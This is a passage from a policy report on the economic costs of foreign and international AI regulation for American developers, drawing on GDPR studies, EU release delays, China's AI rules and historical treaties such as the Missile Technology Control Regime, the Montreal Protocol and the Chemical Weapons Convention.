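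The EU waited only once for the model that ranked highest at the time. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, though software developers in Europe could use it immediately. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Delays have become rarer, and no public release came late in the first five months of 2026.

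The EU has had more delays than the UK, although their data-protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforce the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applies to language models. If so, governments could prevent some delays by giving clear guidance early, without weakening the law.

Products built on the models have sometimes taken much longer. Meta's AI chatbot reached the EU 18 months after its American launch, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, took nine months, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Euronews (2025) put the usual lag for major technology products at three to five months and said regulation was only one reason for it. Some European officials accept the wait. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, said products might come "one, two months, half a year later",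 according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

The most prominent current case is Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would not bring the assistant to European iPhones and iPads that year because of the Digital Markets Act. It said the European Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any rival assistant read users' messages and control their other apps. Apple had proposed launching Siri AI while phasing in safer access for rivals over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

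A Commission spokesperson blamed Apple, saying it had failed to develop a way of giving rivals access that met EU privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought Apple was partly using the delay to put pressure on Brussels. He may be right, but the law clearly matters. Apple planned to offer Siri AI in Europe on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not put under the Act's special duties.

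The EU does not cause every delay in European access to AI models. Euronews reported in September that the EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). A few months earlier, American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

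An American developer that launches late in Europe loses some revenue and perhaps some customers, but it can still train its next model and sell the current one elsewhere. Much of the harm falls on European users, who get the product after American businesses have had months to build it into their work. ACT The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms and blames European and British rules for slowing access to frontier models. Apple has provided much of the group's funding, so it is hardly neutral, but the complaint is plausible. It supports the case against the EU adopting such rules more than the claim that American developers can't cope with them.

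### What economists found about the GDPR

The best numbers for opponents of regulation come from research on the GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any earlier gap between the two places and any trend that affected both equally. Relative to the United States, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals per week after the GDPR, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. The same economists later found a sharper fall when the investor and the firm were in different countries.

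These are large effects, but they cover only the first months, when many investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some investors moved their money from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and America also overstates how much investment the law destroyed, because it counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The gap is still the relevant measure for a question about competitiveness.

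In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. Their evidence that the GDPR caused these changes is weaker than the evidence in the venture study. The store is global and the GDPR applies to any app that serves Europeans, so they had no clean comparison group and relied heavily on the timing of the changes.

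In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and co-authors studied seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. They found that after the GDPR took effect, EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable American firms. They calculated that the GDPR had in effect made data about 20% more expensive. But firms also need computing to turn data into useful information, and the overall cost of producing that information rose by only about 4%.

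In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in countries and industries that sold a lot to the EU with companies in those that sold less. Companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. The study is especially relevant to American developers because it includes companies outside Europe that have to comply to sell there.

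### Did regulation cause Europe's lag?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks critics blame regulation for failures that have other causes. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford gives four main reasons why Europe has produced so few large technology companies:

- A start-up still faces different languages and national laws across the EU, so it can't grow as easily as one in the United States.
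- Europe has less venture capital, and its fragmented capital markets make it harder to raise large sums.
- Bankruptcy law and social attitudes punish failure more harshly, which discourages founders from taking risks.
- The United States has been much better at attracting talented immigrants, many of whom have started technology companies.

The timing also supports Bradford. Amazon, Google and Facebook had all become dominant long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it can't explain why they are American. Earlier European regulation may have played a part, since the EU had a data-protection law from 1995. But that law was much less demanding, and few people would say it mattered more than the lack of capital.

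Bradford's argument and the GDPR studies can both be right, though people often present the argument as a rebuttal. Bradford explains why Europe was already far behind. The venture and cloud studies measure what changed after GDPR, and their method removes long-standing differences such as a shortage of capital. Europe could have fallen behind mainly for other reasons, and GDPR could then have made its position somewhat worse.

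Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further than Bradford and claims that regulation often helps, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The venture study found the opposite in the GDPR's first months. Abiri has stronger evidence from research on environmental law, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But that research concerns mature industries such as steel and chemicals, where a few months' delay matters much less than in AI.

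### How far do the privacy results apply to AI?

Some foreign AI rules apply directly to American developers. Data-protection law is the main reason American language models have reached Europe late. A treaty that required every party to adopt something like the GDPR could be expensive for American developers.

It would be surprising if rules like those for models in the AI Act led to 17% fewer frontier models. The GDPR covers almost every business that holds personal data, even a shop with a mailing list, while the Act's strictest rules for models cover only a handful of companies with enormous budgets. The GDPR also restricts what firms may do with one of their main inputs, whereas the AI Act mostly requires developers to test, document and report on what they have built.

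The studies mostly compare firms inside the regulated territory with firms outside it. American developers are largely outside the AI Act's territory today, because the Act affects only their European business. If Congress applied a treaty to every model developed in the United States, they would be regulated at home, as European firms are under the GDPR. Whether they then fell behind would depend on whether Chinese developers were covered too.

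### Do Chinese developers pay the same in Europe?

On paper, Chinese developers face the same costs as American ones, and European regulators have enforced privacy law against companies from both countries. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for sending European users' data to China.

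The AI Act may be harder to apply equally. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. The Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. Fines are also little threat to a Chinese developer with no European office or revenue, and the Commission can't recall copies that European companies have already downloaded. An American company that sells access to a model on its own servers has much more to lose.

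Chinese developers have so far avoided the EU's voluntary schemes. None of them signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. According to the article, Chinese developers face higher compliance costs in Europe if they don't sign, but signing may bring them up against Chinese restrictions on exporting the weights of frontier models.

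European companies are nevertheless turning to Chinese models, and compliance costs seem to have little to do with it. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. That saving is far larger than any plausible effect of the AI Act on prices. Huxiu also mentions the American export controls of June 2026, which briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide and made European companies worry about relying on American suppliers. Those controls may have helped Chinese developers in Europe more than the EU's rules have.

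### Does the Digital Markets Act single out American companies?

The Digital Markets Act is the strongest evidence for the claim that foreign rules target Americans. In 2023 the European Commission named five American companies and ByteDance as gatekeepers, and it later added Booking.com, an Amsterdam-based travel site with an American parent. The law selects companies by size. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

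Those tests are neutral, but lawmakers also chose which services to cover. The list includes search engines, app stores and virtual assistants, where American companies are strong, and leaves out music streaming, where Sweden's Spotify leads. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the law, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. It's reasonable to suspect that European politicians found the law easier to support because it cost European companies so little. But almost any definition of a dominant platform in 2023 would have covered mostly American companies.

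Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi sell in Europe without Apple's duty to open its phones to rival AI assistants, so Apple has a burden they avoid. But the companies best placed to use that access include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The law therefore takes an advantage from Apple and offers part of it to other American companies. Apple couldn't launch Siri AI in Europe, but users in China, another large market, also had to wait for it, as Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

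### China's own rules

China already regulates AI substantially, which people who say that regulation would let China win often overlook. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent its model from producing banned content, including anything that threatens "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, as a chatbot can, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

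Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, developers must test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They must also check the sources of their training data for illegal content. Chinese authorities had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Congress has not required American developers to pass any comparable test before launching a chatbot in the United States.

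On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These plans are not yet law, so nobody can estimate what they will cost developers.

China's rules don't cancel out whatever burden a treaty would put on American companies. They exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model, or release it abroad, without passing the tests. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has argued that Chinese regulators enforce their AI rules leniently to help the industry grow. Much of the testing also concerns political censorship and would do little to meet an international safety standard. Still, Chinese developers have advanced quickly under a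 real regulatory burden, which weakens the argument that a modest one would cripple American developers.

### Small firms and large ones

The GDPR harmed small companies more than large ones. Frey and Presidente found that small technology firms lost almost twice as much profit as the average exposed company, while the effect on the largest ones was small or absent. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined the outside technology companies that websites use for tasks such as advertising. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to keep Google than its smaller competitors, as one would expect when a law has large fixed costs. Their overall use of these companies had recovered by the end of 2018.

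The Future Society's estimates show the same pattern for AI. The share of investment spent on compliance is about nineteen times as large for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26.

The AI Act's threshold limits the burden on small developers, because most of them never train a model large enough to face the systemic-risk duties. A treaty could do the same, but opponents rarely acknowledge the trade-off in setting a threshold. A high one protects American start-ups but concentrates the burden on the largest American companies, which opponents then describe as discrimination. Lowering it looks fairer between countries but does more damage to small firms.

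### Would common rules be cheaper?

Supporters of a treaty argue that most of the expense comes from having to satisfy many governments at once. Even similar rules can differ in their details. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign approaches broadly agree but differ in their definitions and scope.

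A treaty could deal with this in two ways. Countries could adopt common standards, so that one set of tests satisfied all of them, or they could keep their own standards and agree to accept tests carried out under each other's rules, which is called mutual recognition. The AI Act already leaves some room for mutual recognition. Its Article 39 lets testing bodies in a foreign country assess high-risk systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

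Other industries provide some evidence that divergence is costly:

- In a 2018 survey by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, financial institutions put the cost of divergent regulation at 5% to 10% of their annual turnover. These were the companies' own estimates, and they had an obvious reason to make them high.
- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, estimated in 2022 that separate privacy laws in all fifty American states could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year.
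- Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have a binding agreement to accept each other's safety tests on chemicals. The OECD estimated in 2019 that this saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

The chemicals agreement is the closest parallel to a treaty on AI testing, and its savings have been measured rather than predicted by a lobby. No comparable measurement seems to exist for frontier AI.

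A rough calculation suggests that the direct saving from harmonising the rules would be modest. If five governments each required the full set of evaluations and documents that The Future Society priced at €1.4 million for its largest model, complying with all five would cost about €7 million. Doing the work only once would save less than €6 million, or 0.3% of the investment in the model. Because the saving depends on the cost of compliance, supporters can't easily argue that the cost is small but the saving large, nor can opponents easily argue that the cost is ruinous but the saving negligible.

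Common rules could be worth more for the time they save. In the GovAI data, companies appear to delay products when they don't know how a regulator will interpret a law. If one agreed test settled the question everywhere, a developer could launch in Europe and the United States on the same day. Chinese developers would get the same benefit if China joined, so common rules would lower American companies' costs without necessarily improving their position against Chinese competitors.

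The saving also depends on the EU agreeing to treat compliance with the treaty as compliance with the AI Act. Otherwise, American developers would have to follow both. The Framework Convention doesn't provide for such an agreement. According to Uuk, EU leaders are again pressing for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, which may give Washington some leverage to ask for that provision.

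## What happened to American industries under earlier agreements?

Studies of the GDPR and the AI Act can show what a rule costs the companies that obey it, but not what happens when governments agree on a limit and a rival stays out, leaves or cheats. Earlier agreements offer some evidence about that. Opponents of AI treaties can cite an agreement on missile exports, the naval treaties of the 1920s and the ban on biological weapons. Supporters can cite agreements on foreign bribery, ozone-destroying chemicals and chemical weapons. These six cases are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often treaties hurt American companies. They are more useful for working out how the harm came about, when there was any.

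### Drones and the Missile Technology Control Regime

The best-documented loss of American business comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States and six allies set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rule covers unmanned systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, which members are supposed to export only on rare occasions. The founders were thinking of missiles, but the rule also covers large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper.

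The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes itself as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations. Each partner applies the guidelines through its own laws and at its own discretion, and nobody verifies that it does. People often mistakenly call the regime a treaty. *The Treaty Behind China's Drone Edge*, an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, does so and also says that the regime forbids certain drone exports even to trusted allies.

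China is not a partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime. It agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines and applied to join in 2004, but the partners did not admit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Chinese companies went on to sell armed drones to countries that Washington had turned down. A 2018 RAND report ordered by Congress found that Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had all failed to get American drones and then bought comparable Chinese ones, according to Defense News. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates together took about 41% of China's drone exports up to 2018, based on the shares in CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*.

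*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019) counted 153 armed drones that China delivered to 13 countries between 2014 and 2018, up from 10 drones in the previous five years. The United States delivered five, all to the United Kingdom. RAND expected the export controls on drones to damage the American industrial base. Linden Blue, the chief executive of General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, complained that the restrictions were helping competitors build a customer base that would last at least 20 years. According to FlightGlobal's *China finds its UAV export sweet spot*, the Pentagon told Congress that China "faces little competition for these sales" because most other exporters had accepted restrictions.

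The regime probably caused less of this than critics think. China's most exported drone, the Wing Loong I, carries about 200 kg, and the CH-4, also a popular Chinese model, carries about 350 kg. Both are below the 500 kg threshold, so the regime's strictest rule would not have stopped an American company from selling something similar. The US government let General Atomics sell the Emiratis an unarmed version of its smaller Predator drone in 2013. It was much more reluctant to allow sales of armed drones, and Task & Purpose, a military news site, attributes the growth of China's sales to restrictions under Barack Obama.

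Turkey's success is even harder to blame on the regime, because Turkey has been a partner since 1997. China, Turkey and the United States made a combined 69 sales of armed drones from 2018 to September 2023, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkey's main export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, well below the threshold. It also "generally costs less or performs better than rival models", according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024), which may explain some of its sales.

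The loss was also small compared with the rest of the American arms trade. Armed drones made up less than 0.4% of all arms transfers in 2014–18, by Wezeman and colleagues' measure. Over the same period the American share of the world's arms exports rose from 30% to 36%, and American exports to the Middle East more than doubled. The customers who bought Chinese drones kept buying American aircraft and missiles. Still, drones have become far more important in war since then, and a company shut out of a small market may find it hard to enter once the market has grown. So Blue's complaint deserves more weight than the sales figures of the time suggest.

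Washington eventually loosened the rule on its own. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as part of the regime's less restricted category. The United States still exported few armed drones afterwards, according to CNAS. This also suggests that American policy mattered at least as much as the regime. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Its stated aim was to advance American "competitiveness abroad" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones (Stone and Catchpole, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*).

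It is too early to say how much business the change has brought. General Atomics had signed $12 billion of deals for the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, by July 2026, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. But several large customers, including Britain and India, had ordered theirs before September 2025.

The case supports one of the opponents' main fears, that when a group of countries restrains itself, a capable producer outside the group that does not can take its customers. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that RAND raised no objection to looser American controls, because strict ones might push allies to buy elsewhere. But this cooperation was voluntary, which is what many opponents of AI treaties recommend as an alternative. Because the regime was informal, Washington could reinterpret it without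 asking anyone, and there was no way to hold China to its 1992 promise. A binding agreement would have made it harder for Washington to reinterpret the rules, and might have made it easier to hold China to its promise if China had joined.

### Battleships and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the nearest parallel to a cap on AI development, because it limited how much of a leading military technology each country could have. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years and to keep their fleets of large warships within fixed ratios. Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains.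 A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too.

Walsh (1944), chairman of the Senate's naval committee, writes in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* that the United States initially scrapped ships worth about $300 million, including seven battleships and four battle cruisers still under construction. By January 1929, he adds, Japan had started or paid for 125 new naval vessels, and the United States only 11, excluding small river gunboats.

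Japan was mostly building ships that the treaty let everyone build, so those last figures don't show that the treaty held the United States back. Walsh, who wanted a bigger navy and had no reason to flatter the treaty's opponents in Congress, blames American politics. He says the treaty "merely limited" battleships and carriers, and the country then "practically abandoned all naval construction" because many people thought it should set an example. The count is also crude, since it treats a small submarine as equal to a large cruiser.

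The United States might not have been in a stronger position without the treaty. Congress had authorised an enormous shipbuilding programme in 1916 but was becoming less willing to pay for it. If both countries had kept building, Japan's battleship fleet would probably have ended up well over three fifths the size of the American one.

Japan left the naval treaty system slowly and publicly. It gave notice at the end of 1934, walked out of talks on a new treaty in January 1936, and was free of the limits when they expired on 31 December 1936. The R Street Institute reasonably argues that this left other navies with plans based on the old limits, but the United States had not yet built all the ships the treaties allowed. Franklin Roosevelt had set aside $238 million for ships in 1933, and Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size in 1934. Congress did not authorise a larger one until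 May 1938, almost a year and a half after the limits expired, and 28 senators and 100 members of the House still voted against it.

Guam is a similar case. The treaty barred the United States from fortifying the island, although a military board had recommended a first-class naval base there in 1919. Japan had demanded this concession in return for accepting the lower ratio. But in February 1939, when no treaty prevented it, the House voted 205 to 168 against spending even $5 million on Guam's harbour. A treaty can weaken a country by making people feel safe, and that effect may last longer than the treaty. It is much harder to prove than a legal restriction, though, and a government can guard against it by continuing to build what the treaty allows.

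American shipbuilders suffered more directly. *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, a labour history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, describes the industry as having languished from 1922 until public-works money arrived in the 1930s. The treaty cancelled some of the yards' largest contracts, but the First World War had also left the world with far too many merchant ships. *Shipbuilding in U.S. Declines*, published in the trade magazine Marine Review in 1928, listed the higher cost of building in America and competition from the navy's own yards among the industry's problems. The treaty was probably one of several causes of the slump. It also took battleship contracts away from the companies' British and Japanese competitors.

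The limits changed what the navies competed over. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, American admirals who could not have more battleships or forward bases put more effort into aircraft carriers and long-range submarines, both of which proved more useful in the Pacific war. A cap on training compute could similarly lead developers to look for better algorithms and for ways to get more out of models of the permitted size. The country that was best at this would gain, even if another country had more chips.

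### Biological weapons and the rejected protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but learned the programme's true size only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

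Nobody disputes that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union, the clearest example of secret cheating on a large scale. The R Street Institute also lists South Africa and Iraq as cheats, although Iraq did not ratify the convention until 1991, after its main programme had ended.

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore banned something the country had already given up. It placed almost no burden on American companies, since it allows peaceful research. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a year after the convention took effect, and the American industry went on to lead the world. The Soviet Union gained weapons by cheating, and might have used them in a war, but its civilian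 biotechnology stayed weak.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug companies had worried that foreign visitors could learn valuable details, such as the strain of microbe a company used or the conditions in which it grew. Mahley also argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because so much equipment has both peaceful and military uses.

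The protocol never came into force, so we can't say whether it would have hurt American companies or exposed another Biopreparat. But the United States turned down the verification on offer, partly to protect commercial secrets, which complicates opponents' use of the convention to show that treaties without verification are dangerous. Frontier AI developers have at least as much reason to fear inspectors as drug companies do, because a drug company's process takes years to copy, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

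### Foreign bribery, banned at home first

American bribery law is the closest thing to a test of what happens when the United States regulates alone and its competitors follow later. In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. No other major exporting country had such a law, and several, including Germany and France, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

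In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, more than 30% of the responding companies with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the law. Bill Clinton later put American companies' losses at $30 billion a year. But companies are poor judges of this, because they rarely know for certain why they lost a bid and would rather blame a rival's bribery than their own price.

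Economists who looked at actual business activity disagreed. John Graham's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984) compared American trade in countries where bribery was common with trade in other countries, and found no sign that the law had hurt American companies' competitive position. James Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995) examined investment, joint ventures, aircraft exports and capital per worker between 1977 and 1982, and all four pointed to a sharp drop in American business activity in the countries most prone to bribery. Shang-Jin Wei's *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (1997) found that corruption put off American investors, but not clearly more than it put off investors from other rich countries. If the law were holding Americans back, one would expect corruption to put them off more.

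Hines's result fits the companies' complaints best, but it covers only five years. Those years included an oil shock and the start of the Latin American debt crisis, which could have affected some corrupt countries more than others. Some American companies probably lost business in some markets because of the law, with a national total too small to detect reliably.

In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an international agreement, and in December 1997 the members of the OECD and several other countries signed a binding convention that requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. American companies had good reason to want the convention. They were already barred from bribing foreign officials, so it added little to their costs, and it reduced their disadvantage by putting the same rule on their European and Japanese competitors.

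Foreign competitors' governments have enforced the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention much less strictly than the United States has. In its 2022 report *Exporting Corruption*, the campaign group Transparency International rated 47 leading exporters and found active enforcement in only two, the United States and Switzerland. China, which is not a party to the convention, made foreign bribery a crime in 2011, but Transparency International put it in the lowest category, with little or no enforcement.

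American prosecutors made up for some of this. The American bribery law also applies to foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States and, since 1998, to foreigners who further a bribe while in the country. Siemens, the German engineering company, paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion in 2008, and foreign companies have also paid many of the largest penalties since then. The treaty made these prosecutions easier, because a government that has agreed to punish bribery has less ground to object when the United States punishes one of its companies, and more reason to share evidence.

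The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention seems to have changed companies' behaviour. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) surveyed foreign investors in Vietnam, using a method that let companies report bribes without identifying themselves. Bribery fell among companies from member countries as other members reviewed those countries' enforcement more closely. But *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Wolford, 2021) found signs that companies from countries outside the convention were bribing more. Opponents of AI treaties predict the same pattern, since a treaty can put its members on equal terms with each other and still leave all of them worse off against a competitor outside it.

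In February 2025 Donald Trump paused enforcement of the American law for 180 days, saying it had been applied too aggressively and put American companies at a disadvantage. New guidelines ended the pause that June, but under them prosecutors must consider, among other things, whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. The convention bars considerations of "national economic interest" from influencing enforcement, so the new policy appears to conflict with it. The other parties can criticise the United States in their reviews, but they can't make it prosecute anyone.

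The pause weakens the claim that democracies can be counted on to comply. Because the executive branch decides which cases to bring, a president who thinks a treaty is hurting American companies can do quite a lot about it without withdrawing. That should reassure people who worry that a treaty would trap the United States, but it could also make other governments less willing to trust an American promise on AI.

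### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It began with a freeze and a plan to halve consumption by 1998, and later amendments required a full phase-out. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had spent years disputing the need for rules. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, partly because the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was getting stronger. But DuPont also saw that it might have to act alone. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe had not, and a lawsuit was pushing the Environmental Protection Agency towards further rules. If DuPont had to cut production anyway, it was better off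 if ICI in Britain and the other European producers had to cut theirs too.

DuPont could also hope to profit from an international limit on CFCs. Substitutes cost more to make, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. DuPont had largely shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s for that reason, but the limit created a market for them. CFCs accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company was risking a small part of its business for a chance to lead the market for substitutes.

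The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Other rules restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once most of the large markets had joined, these restrictions made joining in a country's own interest, because staying out would mean losing trade. Developing countries had further incentives to join, since they got ten extra years to comply and a fund that rich countries set up in 1990 paid their conversion costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

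Some producers in China did eventually violate the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, so they didn't need permission to inspect factories. The Chinese government cracked down on the producers, and emissions fell quickly. The violators seem to have been manufacturers who wanted a cheaper way to make foam, and they didn't threaten DuPont or its successors.

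The protocol clearly did not cause American chemical companies to lose the market to foreign competitors, and the company with the most to lose supported a treaty before one existed. This doesn't show that the protocol made American companies more competitive. Their European rivals developed substitutes too, and nobody knows how the industry would have fared under American rules alone.

### Chemical weapons and the fear of being left out

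The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and, unlike its biological counterpart, lets international inspectors into private factories. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be turned into weapons. Companies that make or use certain of these chemicals above set amounts must declare what they do, and some must accept routine inspections. A member country can also demand a surprise inspection of a site where it suspects cheating.

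The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied hard for the United States to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The association had spent years advising the negotiators, and its members had opened their plants for trial inspections, so companies had helped to write the rules that protected their secrets. Staying out would also have hurt their exports, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and from April 2000 it banned trade with them in one class of those chemicals. The association estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't ratify.

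That estimate, about 1% of the industry's exports at the time, came from an industry lobby and was never tested. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Opponents had argued that Libya, Iraq and North Korea would not join, and that small companies would struggle with the paperwork. The law Congress later passed to carry out the convention gave companies extra protection. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. These exceptions weaken the treaty, because other governments can claim the same exceptions.

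There seems to be no public case of an inspector stealing an American company's secrets. That doesn't prove it has never happened, but inspectors have been visiting American plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two decades, and the industry has not turned against the convention. When the US government rejected inspections of biological sites in 2001, it was already accepting them at chemical ones. Chemical makers had more to gain because the convention protected their exports, while drug companies could see only the risk.

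China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States, and Russia followed that November. The convention has not stopped every government from cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, and the next year its operatives used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. These were serious violations, and in Syria many people died. But the violations did not help Russian or Syrian chemical exports, because a few kilograms of nerve agent have no commercial value.

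### The six cases compared

Four features seem to explain most of the difference between the cases. The answers are rough, and several could be argued either way.

| Agreement | Was the main rival bound? | Could others detect cheating? | Did non-parties pay a price? | Did American firms already face the rule at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No. It binds nobody, and China is not a partner | Mostly, once buyers used the drones | No, they gained customers | Partly. Arms exports already needed a licence |
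| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, until the end of 1936 | Mostly. Ships are hard to hide, though Japan understated the weight of some | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on paper | No | No | Not applicable to most firms. The government had already given up the weapons |
| OECD bribery convention | European and Japanese rivals, yes. China, no | Partly, through investigations and informers | No, though American law reaches some foreign firms | Yes, since 1977 |
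| Montreal Protocol | Yes, including China from 1991 | Yes, from air samples, but slowly | Yes, through trade limits | Partly. Spray cans since 1978 |
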